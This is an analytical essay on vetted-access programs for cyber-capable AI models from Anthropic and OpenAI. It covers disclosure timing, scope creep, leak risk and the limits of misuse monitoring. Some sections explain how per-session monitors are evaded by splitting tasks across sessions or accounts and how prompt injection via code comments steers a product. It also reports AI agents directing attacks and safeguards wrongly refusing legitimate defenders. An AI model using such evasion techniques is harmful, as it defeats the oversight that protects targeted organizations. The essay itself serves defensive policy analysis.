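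The restriction also has drawbacks for Microsoft. Customers of the affected companies may get protection later, and Microsoft may learn less from those companies about attacks in their countries. In 2019, Microsoft named two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among the program's top contributors. It removed Qihoo 360 from the program the next year, after the US put export controls on the company.

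An AI provider can't use the same remedy, because it has no head start to shorten. When a partner scans code with a hosted model, the partner may be the first to know about a flaw and may immediately have a legal duty to report it to the state. The provider can decline to admit companies with such duties, or let them scan only their own code and withhold exploits from them. Anthropic already considers whether someone could compel an applicant to share access, and it should also consider whether someone could compel the applicant to share findings. This became more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the program's expansion to organizations in more than 15 countries.

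### Project Glasswing's rules on sharing

The first Glasswing partners had to keep what they found with Claude Mythos Preview inside the program. Anthropic said there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that the partners' access agreements included confidentiality terms. Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that partners had asked for these terms because they were nervous about sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

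The terms protected the partners better than they protected everyone else. A large bank could find a flaw in a widely used program and fix its own systems, while a small bank using the same program was not told about the flaw. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on May 18, 2026 that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, Quartz reported. Sending everything through Anthropic could also have created a bottleneck, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

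The week before, Anthropic had begun telling partners that it was relaxing the terms. Partners may now share findings, tools and code, at their own discretion, with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, the maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public. The spokesperson said that the program had matured and that wider sharing would do more for defense. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* presents the change as a response to criticism. Both explanations are plausible, and the early terms may have been a reasonable way to get nervous companies to join.

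Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms, which means allowing time for fixes and withholding details that would help an attacker. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a fix is released sooner, they publish about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this timetable for the flaws it finds itself.

The new terms also allow partners to share findings with government agencies, which removes a possible legal conflict for a partner whose government demands them. This change does not make the information any safer.

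Some critics wanted wider access to the model rather than wider sharing of its results. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* argues that the 40 to 50 organizations in the program still see the findings first and decide whom to tell. The objection is fair, but giving the model to more organizations would also have led to more findings, held in more places.

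### When a warning helps attackers more

A warning lets some organizations protect themselves but raises the chance that attackers will learn of the flaw. Suppose 1,000 organizations run a program with an unrepaired flaw, and attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding it on their own before the repair is ready. If they find it, they break into every organization that has not protected itself. With no warning, the expected number of victims is 100.

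Suppose that somebody warns all 1,000, and 60 percent can protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature. Even if leaks double the attackers' chance of learning about the flaw to 20 percent, the expected number of victims falls to 80. The warning does more good than harm as long as the attackers' chance stays below 25 percent. But if only 10 percent of the organizations can do anything before the repair arrives, the expected number of victims rises to 180, and the break-even point is about 11 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that before sending a warning, a partner should ask what the recipients could do with it.

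Whether to warn organizations also depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without help. If attackers had a 30 percent chance of finding it and a warning would let 60 percent of the organizations protect themselves, the warning would be worthwhile unless it raised the attackers' chance above 75 percent. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. As such models spread, secrecy delays attackers less and the case for early warnings gets stronger.

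A partner can often improve the trade-off by sharing less detail. An organization that only needs to switch off a feature must know which product is affected and what to change, but it doesn't need a working exploit. A company that writes detection rules needs more technical detail, and the software's maintainer needs enough to reproduce the flaw. Microsoft makes a similar distinction with its tiers.

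Because Anthropic lets partners use their own discretion, the least cautious partner may decide how long a flaw stays secret. A partner has a strong reason to be careful with a flaw in its own product. But if several partners find the same flaw in someone else's open-source code, one of them can publish too much while the others wait for the repair. Requiring partners to agree on the timing with the maintainer before telling a wider group would reduce this risk, although a maintainer who never responds should not be able to block a warning indefinitely.

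### Stockpiles of unrepaired flaws

Even if nobody shares a finding too early, somebody has to store it until the repair is ready. As of May 22, 2026, Anthropic had not yet told the maintainers of the affected open-source projects about 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. Most of the severe flaws it had reported were still unrepaired. Six outside security firms were helping to check the findings, so some of this information was also on their computers.

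Someone who stole a list of unpatched flaws would not need access to Mythos. They could give the descriptions to an ordinary model, or sell them to a broker, as Peter Williams sold Trenchant's tools. Anthropic can shrink its stockpile by reporting flaws faster, but some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need time to write patches. Reporting a flaw that nobody has time to patch also creates another copy of the information.

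Anthropic and its partners could store the exploit separately from the description, encrypt both, and give each outside firm only the flaws it is checking. They could also mark each recipient's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked file would reveal its source. Microsoft has used such watermarks and, after the Exchange attacks, considered bringing them back. Marks work best against someone who copies a file carelessly, as in 2012. They fail if the leaker describes the flaw in his own words or has an AI model rewrite the code.

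Holding back details also prevents outsiders from checking a provider's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without releasing the details. Anthropic has promised to publish much more once repairs are widely installed. Until then, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code calculated from the text. If the report is detailed, its hash gives attackers nothing useful. When the report came out, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had described the flaw months earlier, though not that the flaw was serious.

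## Uses and membership that outgrow the approval

A vetted-access program can outgrow what the provider approved even if nobody breaks in or steals anything. A partner may start using the capability for a new purpose or pass its benefits on to customers, and the provider may admit more partners. These are all forms of scope creep, and they tend to happen in steps that each look reasonable. For example, a bank approved to scan its own code has an obvious reason to scan its main supplier's code too, and the supplier's other customers would want to see the results.

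### NSO Group's customers

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies it has vetted, and that its contracts allow them to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate serious crime and terrorism. Israel's defense ministry must also license the exports.

Some customers have used Pegasus to investigate crime, but also to target journalists and activists. Mexican authorities reportedly used it in the hunt for the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán. In 2017 Citizen Lab, the research group that had traced Hacking Team's software, found that someone had also sent Pegasus links to Mexican journalists, lawyers and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In 2021 Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list and found signs of infection or attempted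 infection on 37 of them. In January 2022 Citizen Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now reported infections on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador.

The clearest example of a changed purpose is the use of NSO's Pegasus spyware in a family court case. In 2021 England's High Court found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used it on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a dispute over the couple's children. The sheikh denied it. NSO had learned of the hacking in 2020, had an adviser warn one of the lawyers, and later ended the contract.

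NSO generally replies that it doesn't operate Pegasus for its customers, cannot see whom they target, and investigates credible reports of misuse. It denied that the leaked list was a list of Pegasus targets. In a June 2021 report, NSO said that it had 60 customers in 40 countries, had turned down more than $300 million in sales over human rights concerns, and had ended contracts with five customers since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million. Court documents made public in 2024 put the number of customers it had cut off at 10. The company's report for 2025 did not include such totals.

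These figures suggest that NSO did sometimes enforce its rules when doing so was expensive. They give little indication of how much misuse it missed. A company that cannot see its customers' targets has to wait for someone else to notice misuse.

WhatsApp gave a rare view of a whole batch of spyware targets. In October 2019 it sued NSO in a US court, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send spyware to about 1,400 phones that spring. Citizen Lab helped to identify the phones' owners and found more than 100 journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Some of those cases may not have been misuse, since a journalist can also be a criminal suspect. But they made up at least 7 percent of the people targeted by one method in a few weeks, which is hard to attribute to one rogue customer.

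The courts rejected NSO's argument that it was immune because it acted for foreign governments. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated US and California hacking laws and broken WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million that October but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. The case did not settle whether any government had gone beyond the approved purpose, because the ruling was about how NSO got into the phones and the governments that chose the targets were not defendants.

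### How an AI partner's purpose could drift

NSO's contracts let its customers decide who counted as a terrorist, much as Hacking Team accepted the Ethiopian agency's word about a journalist. The AI programs rely on words that are similarly open to interpretation, such as "defensive" and "authorized". They also have some of the same kinds of customers, since defense and law-enforcement organizations already use Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

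Suppose a police force gets access to a model that writes exploits so that it can investigate ransomware attacks on hospitals. Its officers will soon come across a suspect's locked phone, which the model could help open. If they have a warrant, they may well regard the work as authorized. The next phone might belong to a witness, or to a reporter who received a leaked document, and the force could get to that point without anyone lying to the provider.

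An AI provider can see more than NSO says it could, because it hosts the model and can read the requests. But a request for an exploit shows the technique and usually doesn't identify the phone's owner. For the most dangerous work, the provider could require the partner to record the target and the legal authority for each job. A false record would at least be evidence of a breach.

A partner's approval can also become broader while its stated purpose stays the same, because the models improve. Anthropic includes new models in each tier of its Cyber Verification Program as it releases them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together and getting around login systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent of the requests, and its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber completed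 95.0 percent. Researchers had complained about refusals, so many honest users wanted this change, but it also made a May review of what a partner could do out of date by August.

Expiry dates would help with both problems. If an approval lapsed after a year, or whenever a much stronger model arrived, the partner would have to describe its current work and the provider would have to review it. But renewals take reviewers' time, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already running late because of high demand. Providers could reasonably require renewal only for the tiers that allow exploit development.

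### From internal use to customer products

Anthropic also sets the scope of approved use by how close a partner's customers come to the model. Every tier covers internal use, which is mainly work on the partner's own systems but also includes independent research under bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Work for customers is external use and requires a separate application, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

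| | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The partner's approved staff | Nothing, as there is no customer | Included in every tier |
| Managed service | The partner's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Software the partner built for a defensive task | The product's results, without the model's raw output | Open to applications, for Defense Access only and with data retention |
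| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly the model's raw output | Not yet available |

In internal use, the people running the model normally test their own employer's systems, so their employer suffers if they damage something.

In a managed service, the systems belong to a client, and the penetration-testing firm has to establish that the client controls them. Anthropic asks the firm how the service works, who operates the model and what customers receive, but checking each new client is largely up to the firm. A dishonest client could ask for a test of a competitor's website and receive a report on how to break into it. A competent tester should catch this, and the slow pace of human work limits the damage if the tester doesn't.

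In a constrained product, the partner's staff do not have to review each result before the customer sees it, so control depends on how well the partner designed the software. A customer who cannot type a prompt may still be able to influence the model by hiding instructions in the material it examines, such as the comments in code submitted for scanning. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope.

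A product that follows all its restrictions can still return dangerous information. A suggested patch shows where the flaw is, just as Microsoft's updates do. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, is meant for code that the customer owns, and it lists each flaw's type, severity and suggested fix. That list would be very useful to someone who had stolen another company's source code. Anthropic requires constrained products to keep data, so investigators could later find out who submitted the code.

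An unconstrained product would give up most of the remaining control. Customers Anthropic had never checked could prompt the model directly, and the partner would in effect run a second access program with its own admission standards. Hacking Team's sales through intermediaries had the same weakness. Anthropic is right to withhold this category, although the words "not yet available" suggest that it expects to open it.

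The number of possible customers also grows at each step. If a testing firm has 75 approved users who can each serve 10 clients a year, it can reach 750 clients a year. A product has no such limit and could have 50,000 customers, while the provider still counts one partner.

Within a few months, OpenAI expanded the approved uses of its cyber models from internal work to customer products. Approved organizations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported on June 22 that OpenAI was letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5, with its reduced safeguards, in the products and services they sold. On August 10, OpenAI opened both of its tiers, including the one for red teaming, to partners that serve customers. By September 3, those partners had more than 35 products and services.

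OpenAI offers partners two routes, which resemble Anthropic's managed services and constrained products. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes managed services in which trained partner staff stay "hands-on-keyboard", and product integrations with bounded tasks and curated outputs. Customers do not get access to the underlying models, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). That announcement lists identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that engagements "can include", depending on the work, so an engagement could lack some of them.

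Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much capability a partner's product may contain. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access, its lowest tier. OpenAI lets partners apply for either tier, and Cisco is testing both in scanners that look for hidden threats in the add-ons AI agents use. OpenAI's approach probably protects customers better when the product works as intended, but it also relies more on the partner's engineering to prevent misuse.

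### How the AI programs grew

Membership of the AI programs grew about as quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described that program, the forerunner of Daybreak, as a pilot. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of people. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with a much smaller group and had grown to about 200 organizations by June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

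| Date in 2026 | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber begins as a pilot |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Project Glasswing begins with about 50 partners |
| April 14 | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber starts expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| June 2 | Anthropic | Project Glasswing adds about 150 organizations |
| September 3 | OpenAI | Daybreak has 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces |
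| October 6 | Anthropic | The Cyber Verification Program absorbs Project Glasswing and offers Mythos models in all three tiers |

OpenAI's total combines organizations with workspaces, so it may count some companies more than once. Anthropic has not given a total for its combined program. Quartz reported that Anthropic also declined to name the organizations it added in June, though the data-management company Rubrik said it was one of them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how careful the newer members are.

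The kind of member also changed. Project Glasswing began with organizations responsible for critical software, but since October an independent researcher with an ordinary Pro subscription can apply for Defense Access and pay for a newer Mythos model with usage credits. That version still blocks offensive work, so the researcher has much less access than a Glasswing partner.

The same reorganization is giving Glasswing's members a broader approval. They are moving into Specialized Access, which has the fewest restrictions of the three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). New applicants for that tier have to justify their need for it, whereas Anthropic chose the Glasswing members mostly because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic did expect penetration testing to be part of Glasswing from the start,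 which reduces the mismatch. But if all of the roughly 200 members move and each fills its 25 places, about 5,000 people will have the most permissive access.

### Why providers keep admitting more members

The early lists left out most of the organizations that needed help. The first Glasswing group had few members from power, water or healthcare, and Anthropic added some in June. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, because other developers would soon have similar models and might release them without safeguards.

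Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders outside the programs faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, starting with US organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, which often protect old systems with very few staff.

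Providers also have a commercial reason to admit more members. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free usage, after which it planned to charge $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) a partner sends to the model and $125 for each million the model produces. OpenAI intends customers to use up its billion dollars within six months. A utility that has built its security work around the model by then will have to pay or work without it. Free trials are an ordinary way to win customers, but a provider that earns money from each new member has a reason to think the next one is safe, just as Hacking Team had a financial reason to keep Ethiopia as a customer.

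The providers are also competing for the same customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were all Glasswing launch partners, and all five were on OpenAI's first list of participants, published nine days after Glasswing began. Applicants turned away by a strict provider may go to its rival instead.

OpenAI argues on grounds of fairness that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear, objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so that a small organization with good evidence gets the same answer as a large one. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's policy plan rules out both unrestricted release and a program for a few selected organizations, and would also distribute tools through security vendors and industry bodies. Fairness is a good reason not to choose members by reputation or connections. It is a less convincing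 reason to move quickly, because people whose hospital or bank suffers from a leak also have a claim to fair treatment, and they had no say in who was admitted. Automatic checks would also repeat any admission error across thousands of applications.

One reasonable rule is that membership should grow only as fast as the controls. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) similarly said the company expected access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved use, and monitoring improved. OpenAI did not quite keep to that order when it expanded Daybreak on August 10. It was still working on better monitoring, which it hoped to introduce in the coming weeks, and its requirement that individuals use hardware keys was three weeks away. Membership counts also understate how much traffic has to be reviewed, because many members use the models heavily.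 NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

### The chance of at least one leak

A simple formula shows what growth does to the risk. Suppose that each partner has the same chance, p, of a serious leak in a year. A serious leak here means that someone outside the program gets to use the capability or obtains dangerous findings. The chance that one partner gets through the year without a leak is 1 − p. If the partners' leaks are independent of each other, the chance that all n partners get through the year is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

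1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 partners has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. With 200 partners, it rises to about 87 percent.

| Partners | Chance of at least one leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one leak if p = 1% | Average leaks a year if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | 20 |

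For a large program, the average number of leaks is more useful than the chance of at least one, which is so close to 100 percent that it barely changes as the program grows. If 100,000 organizations had access and each had a 0.1 percent annual risk of a leak, there would be about 100 leaks a year.

Nobody knows the real value of p for an AI program, but NSO's figures allow a very rough comparison. NSO ended five contracts in about five and a half years and had some 60 customers at the end of that time, or about 1.5 percent of customers a year. That rate includes only misuse that NSO discovered and punished, but deliberate misuse by a government is also different from a leak at a bank. The comparison mainly suggests that 1 percent is not an absurdly high guess.

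To grow from 50 partners to 200 without raising the 39 percent chance of at least one leak, a provider would have to cut each partner's risk from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent, or to about 0.025 percent with 2,000 partners. Growth usually raises the average risk per partner, because the first members are large companies with good security teams and later ones have fewer resources. If the first 50 partners each had a 1 percent risk and the next 150 each had a 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one leak would be 97 percent.

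The formula treats all leaks as equally bad, which makes growth look worse than it is. A leak from a water utility with Defense Access would do less harm than one from a red team with permission to write exploits. A provider should therefore do the calculation separately for each tier and be much slower to add members to the top tier.

### Shared vendors

The formula multiplies the partners' chances together, which is correct only if a leak at one partner doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. People usually assume this independence because the calculation then needs only two numbers, and because there is hardly any data on how leaks cluster. The assumption is also partly true, since some leaks are unrelated, such as one caused by a resentful employee at a bank in Ohio and one caused by a lost laptop at a hospital in Seoul.

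However, partners buy cloud computing, sign-in systems and security software from a small number of companies. Many will be each other's customers, since security vendors are prominent members of both programs. Hackers who get into one widely used vendor may reach many partners at once, as hackers reached many SolarWinds customers through a compromised software update in 2020.

In the extreme case, 200 partners each have a 1 percent risk of leaking in a given year, and all of that risk comes from a single vendor they share. Either all 200 partners leak or none do, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is only 1 percent. The average is still two leaks a year, but all 200 happen together, about once a century.

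A mixture of shared and independent risk is more realistic. If half of each partner's risk comes from the shared vendor and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent, compared with 87 percent under independence. But each year there is also a 1 in 200 chance that every partner leaks together, which is practically impossible under independence. For a given p, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one leak and greatly understates how bad the worst year could be.

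One leak can also make another more or less likely, depending on how people respond. A hacker who finds a weakness in one partner's set-up will probably try it on the rest. But a provider that catches the first leak may tighten its rules for everyone and prevent the next.

Cisco and CrowdStrike belong to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs, so a break-in at either could expose access to both companies' models. An attacker locked out of one company's models might still be able to use the other's. A provider could reduce the risk of many leaks at once by asking applicants which cloud, sign-in and security vendors they depend on, and by preparing to suspend every partner that uses a particular vendor if that vendor reports a break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to tell each other quickly when a shared partner loses control of its access.

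## Monitoring that cannot keep up with use

A provider that hosts its model can record everything partners do with it, but interpreting those records is much harder than collecting them. Traffic grows with every new partner and every AI agent that a partner leaves running overnight, while the provider can add reviewers only by hiring. Many customers also object to the provider keeping the records at all.

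### From traffic to action

Suppose an approved penetration tester asks a model to find a way past a client's login page. The provider's servers log the prompt and answer with the account, credential and time. A classifier scores the exchange as it happens, then allows it, blocks it, or allows and flags it. Other software looks for related sessions, which may come from the same user, the same organization, or several accounts that seem to be working on one task. A person reads the result and decides whether it looks like misuse. The provider can then ask the firm for an explanation, tighten its limits or close the account.

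In addition to these steps, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the Astra model's release, says that accounts the company considers higher-risk get more refusals, and that its monitors examine more of those accounts' activity together.

In monitoring, the long queue forms at human review. Requests can't queue at the classifier because the user is waiting for an answer, so if traffic exceeds the classifier's computing capacity, the provider has to use a quicker, less thorough check. Linking sessions is slower because each new session has to be compared with earlier ones, but it can run in the background.

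Another queue forms after that, because a reviewer can't tell from a log whether a client authorized a test and has to ask the partner. If the provider sends 500 such questions a day and partners take three days to reply, about 1,500 cases are open at any time. In each one, the provider must choose between leaving a possible attacker connected and interrupting a customer who has probably done nothing wrong.

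### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of which are misuse. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other sessions.

Each day the classifier flags 90 misuse sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is actual misuse. At ten minutes each, the flags take about 1,680 hours to review, a full day's work for 210 people. The provider would have to employ nearly 300 reviewers to cover all seven days, since each works only five days a week.

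The number of reviewers depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| Innocent sessions wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Full-time reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,100 | 0.09% | 2,085 |
| 0.1% | About 10,090 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 0.01% | About 1,090 | 8% | 23 |
| 0.001% | About 190 | 47% | 4 |

Catching more misuse usually raises the false-alarm rate, because the simplest way to do it is to flag sessions with lower suspicion scores, and many of those are innocent. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, catching 99 percent of the misuse instead of 90 percent would add only nine flags a day.

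When a provider has too few reviewers, its backlog of flags grows every day. With 150 people on duty instead of 210, the provider clears 7,200 flags a day and leaves 2,890 unread. After 30 days nearly 87,000 are waiting, and a flag that joins the back of the queue will wait 12 days. Reviewers can take the most severe flags first, but then nobody reads the mild ones, and some of those will come from the early stages of a serious attack.

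A provider can have a language model read the flags before people do. If the model correctly dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5 percent of the real cases, about 585 flags a day would remain, enough for 12 reviewers. Some automated screening is probably unavoidable at this scale. But the same things may fool both the model and the classifier, and if they do, the model would dismiss far more than 5 percent of the real cases.

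### Why vetted users are harder to monitor

Good vetting lowers the share of flags that are real misuse. If the admission checks keep out nine of every ten bad users, only 10 misuse sessions a day remain in the example. The same classifier then catches 9 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who sees one real case in more than 1,000 flags will struggle to stay alert.

Vetted users also set off more false alarms, because their approved work resembles an attack. Suppose red teams run 50,000 sessions a day and a classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of them. That makes 10,000 false alarms a day, as many as in the earlier example, which had 200 times as much traffic.

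The provider has also relaxed its blocking for vetted users. When a classifier misses something on an ordinary account, the model may still refuse, and a long run of refusals is a useful warning. On a red team's account the model usually complies, so the provider depends much more on someone noticing misuse afterwards.

Even the relaxed safeguards interrupt honest users. Anthropic warns approved members that some permitted work may be refused or blocked while the company reduces false positives. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to stop some legitimate tasks, including a few with no obvious connection to security. Complaints about these interruptions give a provider good reason to make its classifiers more precise, but they also create commercial pressure to take the easier step of making the classifiers more lenient.

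With vetted users, the provider can at least ask in advance what they will be doing. A testing firm could register each job's targets and dates, and the classifier could then mainly flag work outside those targets and dates. If this cut the false-alarm rate on those 50,000 sessions from 20 percent to 1 percent, the queue would shrink from 10,000 flags a day to 500, which about 10 reviewers could handle.

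### Tests of monitoring across sessions

Most monitors assess one session at a time. Someone can get around them by dividing a harmful job among several sessions or accounts, so that each part looks harmless. For *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind to test defenses. An ordinary monitor caught it about a fifth as often as it caught earlier types of attack.

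One monitor gives each session a suspicion score and converts its text into a list of numbers, so that sessions about similar tasks have similar numbers. It then adds the session to the nearest group of earlier ones, regardless of which accounts they came from. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reviews its most suspicious sessions together to determine whether they are parts of one attack. Comparing a session with a limited number of groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session, and about 99 percent of traffic had almost no extra delay.

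In a test with 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of the innocent conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Both monitors did better with only 10 innocent conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's lead shrank when the innocent traffic became very large.

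A provider could not have people review this many false alarms. At a rate of 1.47 percent, 10 million sessions a day would produce about 147,000 of them, enough to occupy some 3,000 reviewers. The monitor ran on a small model from April 2025, so one running on a current model would probably be more accurate. But the test was easier than monitoring a vetted program in one important way, because it counted exploit tasks as forbidden and hid them among ordinary programming and web tasks. The monitor therefore mostly had to recognize offensive work. Nearly all the work on a red team's account is offensive, so the monitor would have to recognize which of that work was unauthorized.

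A calculation shows why linking sessions works, and why it works less well for vetted users. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is misused, and that misused accounts set off a mild warning in 30 percent of their sessions while honest accounts do so in 3 percent. One warning then multiplies the odds of misuse by ten, which raises the chance to only about 1 in 10,000. Warnings in five out of five sessions multiply the odds by 100,000, which raises the chance to about 50 percent.

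This calculation assumes that an honest account's warnings are independent. That is roughly reasonable for most customers, since an accountant, for example, rarely does five suspicious-looking things in a row. But a penetration tester who spends a week on one exploit may set off five warnings for the same innocent reason, and the fifth then adds almost no evidence of misuse beyond the first.

*Magnet* (2026) also argues for monitoring the whole user or organization. In tests on nine models, tasks divided among separate sessions succeeded 37.4 percent of the time on average. Results varied a lot, and dividing the task made little difference for a few models, including GPT-5.4. Better training can therefore prevent some of the misuse that monitoring would otherwise have to catch.

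None of this establishes how common such misuse is. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that measuring it would require providers' private logs, and that each provider would see only part of the work if a user spread it over several. But it does happen. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that in September 2026 Anthropic described another operation, against roughly 50 organizations, in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others.

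### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A provider that has deleted last week's sessions cannot link them to today's. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule applied on every platform, including to organizations that had zero data retention for other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. Stolen credentials are another case, since each of the thief's requests may look ordinary on its own.

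The original terms let a small group of approved reviewers read conversations only if the system had flagged them for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers could not copy or download the text, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they opened a conversation. The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is somewhat looser and gives a flag for "potential harm" as an example of when review can happen. Anthropic also used to keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it, and now a flag is enough. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, most of the conversations kept longer would be innocent.

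Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Any fixed period favors a patient attacker. Someone who does one suspicious thing a week leaves only four or five traces in a 30-day record, compared with 30 for someone who does one a day. A longer period would catch more slow attacks but expose more of everyone else's work.

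Customers had serious objections to data retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports. When a new company stores their data, they also have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Retention also creates a security risk, at least for vetted programs. Thirty days of a red team's prompts and outputs would include working exploits and lists of unrepaired flaws, and anyone who broke into that store could take many partners' findings at once.

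### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the records to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 organizations helped design it, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

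The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypts them with its own keys and sets the access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case and send it to the customer's security staff. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the staff have to look up the conversations in their own storage, and no Anthropic employee reads them.

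The system entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec, the cloud company runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on one of Google's two versions, and the data never leaves that company's environment. The 30-day rule remains the default for customers who do not use the system, unless Anthropic has exempted them. In December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

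Sending flags to the customer can make them easier to resolve, and it spreads the work of reviewing them. A bank's security team knows who its testers are and which jobs they have this week, so it may resolve in two minutes a flag that an Anthropic reviewer could not resolve at all. If 1,000 organizations shared the 10,090 daily flags equally, each would get about 10, which would take less than two hours to read.

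Help Net Security observed that each customer now has to find people to read its Safety Cases. A large bank already has a team that handles alerts around the clock. A water utility with two technicians may leave the cases unopened, and the provider would then lose the protection it expected from them. Anthropic could check for this without seeing any content by recording how long each customer takes to open a case.

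Anthropic also did not say how much time the window covers. It described monitoring across sessions and accounts but did not say whether the system can connect accounts belonging to different customers. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested depends on such connections, which are harder to make when each customer keeps its records in separate storage under separate keys.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

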